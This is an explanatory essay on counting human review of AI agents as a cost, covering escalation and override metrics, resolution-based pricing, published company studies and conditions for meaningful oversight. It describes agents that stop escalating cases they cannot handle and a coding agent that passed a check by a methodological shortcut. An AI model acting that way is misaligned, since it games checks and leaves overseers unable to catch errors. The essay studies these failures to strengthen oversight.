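# Counting human oversight as a cost when AI agents are deployed

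## What does it mean to count human oversight as a cost?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, issuing refunds or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, uses much the same definition. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the user can still decide what to do with the answer, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake, for example by paying out money. Organisations therefore often have people check, approve, correct or stop what their agents do. This work is human oversight, and the people who do it are reviewers.

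Counting human oversight as a cost here means treating the time people spend reviewing an agent's work as an expense to reduce, like computing charges. Reviewers are paid, and they work more slowly than software. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that effective oversight can add significant costs and undercut the main attraction of an agent, which is that it works on its own. Organisations that deploy agents often track how many human minutes each decision takes and how often the agent hands a case to a person, and they treat lower numbers as better. Review also gives people a chance to stop a wrong action, but that benefit is much harder to include in the accounts, since an error that a reviewer misses may leave no record.

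### Where a person can step in

Before taking an action, an agent can pause and send an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow that one action. A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. Afterwards, someone can audit what the agent did and correct or reverse it where that is still possible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, describes two earlier kinds of oversight work, setting the agent's limits before delegating a task and drafting a plan with it. Both take time that a log of approval prompts would not include.

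What a person can still prevent depends on when they step in. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, draws the line at the moment the agent's tool call leaves the system. Until then, anyone with the authority can block the action. Afterward, they have to undo its effects, and some effects can't be undone. If an agent takes an irreversible action and only then asks a person, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification, not control. An audit can still reveal a pattern across hundreds of cases that no single approval would show, but it comes too late to help the first customer affected.

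Requiring human approval adds delay as well as wage costs, because work has to wait for a decision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, but notes that the resulting bottleneck gives organisations a reason to narrow the scope of oversight. It proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and letting the rest continue.

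People also shift their oversight from one point in an agent's work to another. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Part of the rise in automatic approval may simply reflect users changing a default setting. Either way, an organisation that counted only approvals would have recorded a decline in oversight and missed the increase in interruptions.

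### A refund agent

The following sections use an example with invented figures. A company uses an agent to decide refund requests. In a month, the agent makes 10,000 decisions and escalates 2,000 of them. Escalation means that the agent or a rule hands a case or action to a person. Each escalated case takes a reviewer 3 minutes, and a reviewer costs $40 an hour. The month's review therefore takes 100 hours and costs $4,000, or $2 per review.

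The example gives a count as well as a percentage because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns, a rate alone is not enough to run an operation. The organisation also has to know how many cases will reach its people. Reviewing 20% of 10,000 refunds a month is less than one full-time job, but reviewing 20% of a million would take 10,000 hours a month.

### Four numbers and what moves them

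Four metrics recur in this field, under many names:

- **Human-minutes per decision** = total minutes people spend reviewing ÷ all decisions the agent handles. For the refund agent, 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6.
- **Escalation rate** = cases escalated ÷ all cases. Here, 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20%.
- **Override rate** = cases in which the reviewer rejects or changes what the agent proposed ÷ cases reviewed. If reviewers changed 100 of the 2,000, it would be 5%.
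- **Share finished without a person** = cases closed with no human involvement ÷ all cases. Here it is 80%, provided the agent really did finish every case it kept.

If people review only escalated cases, human-minutes per decision equals the escalation rate multiplied by the average review time in minutes, which for the refund agent is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Either factor can fall for good or bad reasons, lowering the product. The table shows four ways the refund agent's figure could halve.

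| What changed | Decisions | Escalated | Escalation rate | Minutes per review | Human-minutes per decision | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 3 | 0.6 | $4,000 |
| A better agent needs help half as often | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | $2,000 |
| The agent stops asking in 1,000 cases where it still needs help | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | $2,000 |
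| The company adds 10,000 simple refunds, none of which needs a person | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | $4,000 |
| Reviewers look half as long | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 1.5 | 0.3 | $2,000 |

The better agent and the agent that has stopped asking have the same figures in every column, so a manager with only these figures could not tell them apart.

A fall in human interventions can reflect real improvement. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate makes the fall persuasive because it measures results and does not depend on how much anyone intervened.

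Counting only review minutes can leave out other human work. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) analyses the automation of internal company reviews and counts the hours spent on exceptions, verification, correction and maintenance. On that fuller count, automating most cases can still increase total labour if the remaining cases are hard enough or the system needs enough upkeep. Suppose engineers spend 60 hours a month repairing the refund agent's rules. The true figure is then 0.96 human-minutes per decision, although the review queue still shows 0.6. Recorded time also doesn't prove that people are checking carefully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. A fall in recorded minutes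 could therefore come from cutting either careful checks or ineffective ones.

An escalation rate combines different kinds of events. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, the documentation for its agent-building product Copilot Studio, separates escalations that a business rule requires from those that happen because the user is stuck and those that the user requests. In its example of a business rule, any transfer above $25,000 goes to a person. Raising that limit to $50,000 would lower the escalation rate even if the agent and the customers stayed the same.

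The mix of cases matters as much. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a customer-service agent on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in a randomised field experiment in August 2024. People took over in 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent handled under supervision: 44.1% after a monitoring algorithm detected a problem beyond the agent's ability, 8.6% after it detected a frustrated customer, and 12.3% on the supervisor's own initiative. These were already the easy chats, since only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data were standard enough for the agent to attempt. A stricter entry rule would probably have lowered the 65% without improving the agent. Canale makes the general point that excluding difficult cases after seeing the failures changes the task.

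Systems with similar accuracy can also need different rates of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison made with READY, a method for testing which of an agent's cases need a person. Two systems were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy when working alone, but one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6% to reach the same 76% reliability. The most likely explanation is that the system needing less review gave better signals about which of its cases were doubtful. An organisation can therefore legitimately reduce escalations by choosing more carefully which cases to escalate.

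Counting oversight as a cost can discourage an agent from asking for it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats every action an agent takes as an implicit decision not to escalate, and weighs the labour cost of asking a person against the cost of a wrong action. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. Assuming the person always gets the case right, asking is cheaper whenever *p* is below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). If an error costs twenty times as much as a review, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If a manager counts each escalation at double its wage cost because it also makes a target harder to meet, the threshold drops to 90%. The agent then acts alone when it is between 90% and 95% sure, even though an error costs the company the same as before.

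A change in the override rate is hard to interpret, whether it rises or falls. A fall may mean that the agent proposes fewer wrong refunds, that requests have become simpler, or that reviewers have begun approving proposals without checking them. The rate also falls if the agent doesn't escalate its most doubtful cases, because reviewers then see the safer ones and find less to change. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejection and correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time spent, and qualitative reviews of cases. It cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. The override rate becomes informative once someone knows independently how many of the agent's proposals were wrong.

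The share of cases finished without a person may fall because the agent has begun to ask for help in cases it used to get wrong, which is an improvement, although a fall usually looks like bad news to managers. A rise can come from any of the causes in the table except shorter reviews, and also from customers giving up. Workato's product documentation, *AgentX Support*, describes its "Self Service Rate" as the percentage of conversations resolved without a handover, but the formula divides conversations without a handover by total conversations and does not measure whether the problem was solved. Microsoft reports abandoned sessions separately, but Copilot Studio can also class a session as resolved when it times out without confirmation from the user. In the Taobao experiment, the chats that the agent finished alone were 64.6% shorter than comparable chats with human workers, and customers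 came back about the same problem no more often, but they rated the service 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale.

Two counts may differ even when both are made honestly. According to Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, one of the company's products may split a continuing interaction into several sessions while the other counts it as a single conversation, so their escalation and resolution rates can differ for the same customers. Anyone comparing such rates first needs to know what each product uses as the denominator.

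### Recording, targeting and paying

An organisation can do three quite different things with these numbers.

Counting human oversight can mean just recording how often people step in. *AI agent metrics*, a documentation page for the customer-service product of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines an "AI Handoff Rate" as the percentage of contacts handled by AI agents that went on to human agents or additional support. Tracking that rate doesn't commit anyone to lowering it, and a sudden drop could as easily prompt an investigation as a celebration.

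Counting human oversight as a cost can mean setting a target for reducing it. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP04 Define and track KPIs for agent workflows* lists the escalation rate among its key performance indicators (KPIs) and recommends baselines and alert thresholds. An alert only prompts someone to look at the rate. The rate becomes a target when, for example, a manager tells the refund team to cut escalations from 20% to 10% by the end of the quarter. *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents* (Fateh and Liu, 2026), written for Google Cloud, gives a reason for such a target by describing support tickets handled without escalation as a direct cost reduction. Its metrics also include how often people later revert an agent's work, which provides a check on quality that an escalation target alone lacks.

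A company can also tie pay to how much oversight is used. The refund company might give reviewers a bonus for short reviews, or pay its software vendor a fee for each refund that no person touches. Piece rates are similar, because workers aren't paid for extra time spent checking. The Taobao workers whom Wang and colleagues studied were paid by chat volume for the chats the agent could attempt, whether they supervised the agent or did the work themselves.

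Recording a number is hard to object to. The question is whether setting a target for human review time or escalations, or paying people and vendors by them, makes oversight worse or only makes it cheaper. *READY or Not* (2026), which sets out the READY method, offers a way to state the difference. The reliability of the whole arrangement is the sum of two parts:

reliability = (share the agent finishes × its accuracy on those cases) + (share escalated × the rate at which reviewers resolve them correctly)

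If the bill falls and this sum does not, oversight has become cheaper without becoming worse. It has become worse if reviewers resolve a smaller share of the cases they see, or if the agent keeps cases that it gets wrong and a reviewer would have got right. The reviewers' success rate needs particular care. The method allows a company to measure it or assume it, and a company that assumes its reviewers are always right will conclude that shorter reviews do no harm. Whether reviewers are right depends on whether they have the information, time, authority and motive to change the outcome.

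Reviewers' attention can also fail when there is no target, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) names several of the ways. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system by a person who expects it to be right. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), it appears in experts as well as novices. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval prompts, until review becomes reflexive, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it. Poor review under a target therefore does not show that the target caused it, because the same reviewers might have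 missed the same errors with as much time as they wanted.

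## Who counts oversight this way, and what do they do with the numbers?

Cloud providers, customer-service vendors and AI companies publish figures on how often people step in while AI agents work. Most of these companies record the figures without committing to lower them. Some openly aim to reduce human involvement, and some customer-service vendors earn more when people step in less often. Companies seldom publish their internal targets or bonus schemes, so both practices are probably more common than the public examples suggest.

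### Advice to people who build agents

AWS groups escalation rate with task completion rate, resolution time and error rate as measures of an agent's reliability. It puts decision accuracy and user satisfaction in a separate group that measures quality. AWS advises teams to observe a new agent for two to four weeks to establish a baseline, then have software flag unusual changes in the metrics. Teams review the agent after a warning and act on a critical alert. Engineers and business managers see the same weekly dashboard.

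AWS records the escalation rate without saying that a lower one is better, and it warns that a dashboard missing any group of measures can mislead. But none of the measures it lists shows how many wrong actions reviewers catch. AWS also recommends alerts with a baseline that adjusts automatically as the workflow matures, because they can catch gradual declines that a fixed threshold would miss. Yet if an agent escalates slightly less every week, the baseline might fall with the rate and never trigger an alert. A team could guard against that by keeping the original baseline for comparison.

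The guidance that Fateh and Liu wrote for Google Cloud comes closer to treating human involvement as a cost. It draws on an agent that drafts fixes for errors in Google's technical documentation for a person to verify. One of their metrics, "time-to-verify", is the time between the agent finishing and a person approving the work. If review takes longer than doing the task by hand, they conclude that the agent causes more friction than it is worth. Another metric, "output friction", is how often a person has to take over a task that the agent started.

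Their own experience shows that a company can shorten time-to-verify by making ownership clear, without asking anyone to read faster. When a technical writer owned a documentation error and the agent assisted, verification was quick. When the agent owned it, the work took longer because nobody was sure who should check the fix. The team therefore made the agent a collaborator and left ownership with the writers.

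Fateh and Liu interpret frequent intervention as a sign that people don't trust the agent, and suggest that it may work better if it acts only when asked, which gives it less freedom. A manager could instead respond to the same figure by telling people to intervene less. Calling interventions "friction" makes this tempting, because the word covers both fussing over wording and stopping a serious mistake.

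### A steady escalation rate as a sign of trust

Salesforce (2026) cites its customers' steady escalation rate as evidence that trust is deepening. Its Agentic Enterprise Index covers businesses that used Agentforce, its platform for building agents, between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of customer-service chats that agents handled grew 170-fold over five quarters, while the share they escalated to people held steady at 32%. On a companion page, Salesforce treats a steady rate of cases resolved without a person as proof that agents can take on more work without making customers' experience worse.

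The figures can't prove that. Salesforce reports that agents solved seven in ten chats without human help, which is almost exactly the share left after the 32% that went to a person, so it seems to count every chat that wasn't escalated as solved, even if the customer gave up. The index also covers only businesses that had agents running in every month of the period, so it would leave out a company that switched its agent off after complaints.

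The agents' work also changed during 2025, as the number of different skills the average agent could use rose from two to six. If the cases became harder, a steady escalation rate could mean either that the agents improved or that they kept cases they should have escalated.

The work left to people also grew with the volume. At Salesforce's rate, a business whose agent went from 1,000 chats a month to 170,000 would go from 320 escalations to 54,400. Unless it hired many more people, its staff would have less time for each escalated customer.

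Salesforce's example of the jewellery company Pandora is more informative because it includes customers' opinions. At peak times, Pandora's agent handles 60% of routine support requests, and the company's Net Promoter Score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend it, rose by 10%. Other changes at Pandora could have contributed to the rise, but a company that tracks both figures might notice if the agent were driving customers away.

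### Charging for cases that no person touches

Salesforce's index counts as recording, although the company uses it for marketing. Some vendors tie their income to the same kind of number. In 2023 Intercom, which sells customer-service software, priced its Fin agent at $0.99 for each case it resolved. Intercom counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, so the count included cases where the customer silently gave up. Zendesk, a competitor, announced in 2024 that it too would charge for problems its agents resolved without a person.

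Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation, and in 2025 it added the option of paying $0.10 per action. Neither price depends directly on whether a person takes over, but under per-action pricing Salesforce earns more when the agent does more before handing over a case.

Charging by resolution protects the buyer from paying for an agent that can't close cases and gives the vendor a reason to improve the agent. But it can also reward the vendor when the agent stops asking for help it needs. Suppose the company with the refund agent pays its vendor $1 for every refund that no person touches. The agent finishes 8,000 refunds a month alone, so the vendor earns $8,000. If the agent stops asking in 1,000 cases where it still needs help, the vendor earns $9,000. The company pays the extra $1,000 but saves $2,000 on reviewers. Both firms' accounts improve that month, and the wrong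 refunds appear later, if anyone finds them. Returning the fee whenever an audit found a wrong decision would remove part of the vendor's gain.

### Agents that wait for people

AI companies have begun to measure how long their agents wait for their employees. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output at the company. They used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. By August 2026, agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, not counting agents that run entirely on their own.

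In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents also rose from 10% to 22%. This "meta-work" includes building tools to monitor agents and setting one agent to review another's output.

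Employees could not have solved the problem by reading more. The study estimated how long a person, reading 250 words a minute, would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) compared some of the results with a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
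| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reviewers rarely need to read every word an agent produces. Anthropic's engineers couldn't do so even if they read for all 168 hours of the week, so someone or something has to choose what they look at.

The agents were little help with that choice. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about system failures, attributes this to the agents' poor grasp of what the engineer is doing and how urgent each request is. Removing the trivial requests would save human time and probably improve oversight, because the engineer would have more attention for the serious ones.

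Hochstein also objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. This is a serious gap, because an employee who waits still draws a wage, while a waiting agent produces no text and uses little computing power. Waiting does delay the work, but how much that matters depends on the task. An idle rate of 80% could include time when an engineer is carefully checking a risky change, or time when the engineer is at lunch. A company trying to lower the rate would save time in both cases, but in the first it would be cutting oversight.

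Anthropic records these numbers, and the study includes no target for reducing them. Even so, one employee told the researchers about unending pressure to move as fast as possible and to use Claude for everything.

Other people can turn a recorded number into a target. Less than three weeks after the study came out, Fortin (2026) used its figures to introduce five ways to spend less attention per decision. His post, *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, appeared on the blog of Kin, an AI software company. Attention per decision is close to human-minutes per decision, so his advice treats the time a person spends on each decision as the thing to reduce.

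Anthropic has also published figures on oversight for the opposite reason. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measurements to help the public follow AI development, including one of how well people oversee agents' actions. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Here, an improvement means that people are better able to step in, and a company gains nothing by showing that they step in less often.

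### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy also recorded several kinds of human involvement. As Claude Code users gained experience, they approved fewer steps and interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they oversee the agent rather than a loss of oversight.

The agent's own behaviour partly supports this reading. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Users who no longer approved every step therefore still received questions when the work became difficult. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

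A simple count of these stops is hard to interpret because they happen for different reasons. When Claude Code stopped itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval before an action in only 11%. When people interrupted, they were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases. They interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns therefore does not mean that experienced users caught nearly twice as many mistakes.

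Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks carry more risk, an organisation would want the opposite pattern. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

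A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. Because the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, Anthropic argues that the models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The phrase makes unused autonomy sound like waste, and a manager could easily read it as a reason to intervene less, though the study sets no target.

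The study's evidence has several weaknesses:

- **The measure of success.** Claude judged which of the Anthropic staff's tasks were hardest and whether each one succeeded. The doubled success rate that accompanied the fall in interventions is therefore less independent of the agent than it first appears.
- **The users compared.** The comparison by experience covers people who joined after 19 September 2025. To reach the 750 sessions of the most experienced users before the study came out, a person would have needed about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other people from the start.
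- **The tasks.** Experienced users may attempt harder work, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.
- **The field.** People can run software and test it before release. Anthropic notes that the same shift may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Anthropic nevertheless concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The argument is plausible, but the study did not compare how many harmful actions each style of oversight stopped. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a coding agent with an automatic mode, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that lets users run longer tasks with fewer approval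 prompts.

### A team that made human review optional

One team at OpenAI set out to use less human attention. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal software product in five months by having Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write all the code. Lopopolo calls human time and attention the team's one truly scarce resource. People may review pull requests (proposed code changes) but don't have to, and the team has moved almost all review to other agents.

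The amount of code explains the decision. A team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day, and ended up with roughly a million lines of code. That is an average of at least 650 lines per pull request, so an engineer who reviewed everything closely would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day. This would have taken much of the working day and removed much of the speed the team wanted.

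The engineers shifted their effort from examining each change to designing the checks that every change must pass. They wrote their standards into automatic tests that block code with the wrong structure. They also gave Codex access to the running application so that it could reproduce a fault, fix it and record a video of the result. Codex escalates to a person only when a decision requires judgment.

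Cleanup offset some of the work the agents saved. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, fixing poor code the agents had produced, and a count of review minutes alone would have left that time out. The team later wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents find and repair violations. A person can review most of those repairs in under a minute.

Lopopolo defends light review by arguing that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where output is low. His claim about corrections depends on mistakes being reversible. A faulty change to an internal product with a few hundred users can usually be undone the same day, but a company may never recover a wrong refund. Lopopolo reports how much the team produced but not how many faults reached users, so his account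 shows that the approach is fast but not how safe it is. He also cautions that the results depend on heavy investment in this particular codebase, and that nobody yet knows how well such a system will stay coherent over several years.

A reply on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, accepts much of this approach but not its aim. According to the reply, a good harness (the instructions, tools and checks around an agent) should direct human input to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it. A team with this aim would have to find out whether people are looking at the right things, whereas a team trying to eliminate human input could judge itself by the hours that remain.

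### Research tasks finished unaided

OpenAI also measures how often agents finish research work without help. Its report *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how coding agents are speeding up AI research at the company. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

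This is recording. The measure is better than an escalation rate because a task counts only if the agent succeeds, so an agent that stopped asking for help and then failed would not score higher. However, OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the period, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate while the agents also improved. The measure also leaves out the value of useful help. If a researcher spends two minutes correcting an agent and saves a day's work, the task no longer counts as unaided, even though the company is better off.

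Over the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The people intervening were also dividing their attention more. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents running at once. In its earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. That can remain true as the share of unaided tasks rises, because a person can leave the agent alone during a task and still judge the result before anyone relies on it.

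### Companies that are keeping human approval

Many businesses seem to be more cautious than the AI companies. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. The site asked respondents whether their companies let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share answering yes to either fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

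The August figure combines the 32% who already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who were working towards allowing them. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

A fall of 19 percentage points in a month is large enough to raise doubts about the samples. The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the main figure is based on roughly 118 people. The two surveys drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. August's group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, though the main figure fell among them too, from 88% to 61%. The results are reasonable evidence that many companies still want a person to approve changes, but weaker evidence that opinion across the market shifted suddenly.

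Many respondents had a good reason to be cautious, though the surveys don't establish why they were. Of those whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that in the previous year at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. When asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% of the August respondents chose human review, slightly more than chose any other option.

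## What makes a human review meaningful?

A company can require human approval and still get very little from it. If the reviewer sees only a summary, has ten seconds to answer and expects trouble for saying no, the approval is a formality. Judging whether a metric erodes oversight first requires knowing what a reviewer needs in order to catch and stop a wrong action.

### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

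Causal power means that the person can change the system's actions or their consequences. Someone reviewing a refund has it if the payment waits for her answer, but not if the stop button is broken or everyone ignores her objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the agent is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. For a refund, this probably means seeing the order history and the customer's messages, and having time to read them.

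Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive. A reviewer may lack it if she is exhausted, or if her work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A reviewer who cares more about keeping the queue short than about getting a refund right fails this condition even if she meets the other three.

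All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the case. The account by Sterz and colleagues can show which condition a new target would weaken, but it doesn't say how much is enough, so it can't settle whether three minutes is long enough to review a refund.

Sterz and colleagues also list workplace factors that help or harm oversight. Time pressure can reduce epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, for example when a person has only a split second to override the system. Conflicting roles can undermine a person's intentions. Their example is a hiring manager who must invite the strongest candidates but also correct unfair rankings, even when that means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. A reviewer with a target for short reviews is in a similar position. Accountability can help or harm, since people who have to explain their decisions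 may pay closer attention, but a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful case through. Sterz and colleagues arrived at these links by reasoning and say that many of them still need empirical research.

Employers also have some influence over reviewers' intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, although good design may not stop a person with a conflict of interest.

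### Knowing how an agent reached its result

An agent chooses its method as well as its answer, so its reviewer has more to find out. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studies this problem at a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

One task used videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's figures fell within the permitted margin and it passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had produced the figures. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly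 wrong answer.

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention. Knowledge and observation roughly correspond to epistemic access, and control and intervention to causal power. Their list doesn't separately include the reviewer's attention or motives, so the account by Sterz and colleagues is more useful for studying targets and bonuses. But Passi and Singh better explain how the parts depend on each other. For example, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide ways to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

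A complete record of what AI agents did is seldom usable by a reviewer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need 29 minutes to read them all and would get through only about a tenth in three minutes.

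Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only if they also give reviewers the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully.

### When people can't do what the rules ask

People may not be able to meet these conditions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement. Others require officials to keep their discretion, or call for "meaningful" oversight by people who can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do these things. For example, police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

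Freedom to override a recommendation isn't enough either, because people often override recommendations they should accept. Judges in several parts of the United States have regularly rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in detention.

Green also argues that requiring ineffective review can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. There is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court was relying on judges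 to correct errors that they often fail to correct.

Green's evidence applies better to some agents than to others. Much of it concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Nobody can look that up, but someone reviewing a refund can check whether the parcel arrived. Green's argument is stronger for work like the fruit-fly analysis, where checking the result properly takes expertise and a close look at the method.

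Human review also gives an organisation someone to blame. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

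Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Headlines blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but the control room didn't show them the level of cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had followed instructions to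 cut corners when testing valves, to save time and money.

The four conditions explain why such blame is misplaced. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An employer can take these away by cutting the time for each review while keeping the reviewer's name on the decision. Reviewers in that position may notice the loss. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a drone crash than participants who had a choice.

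### Why a fallible reviewer may still be worth having

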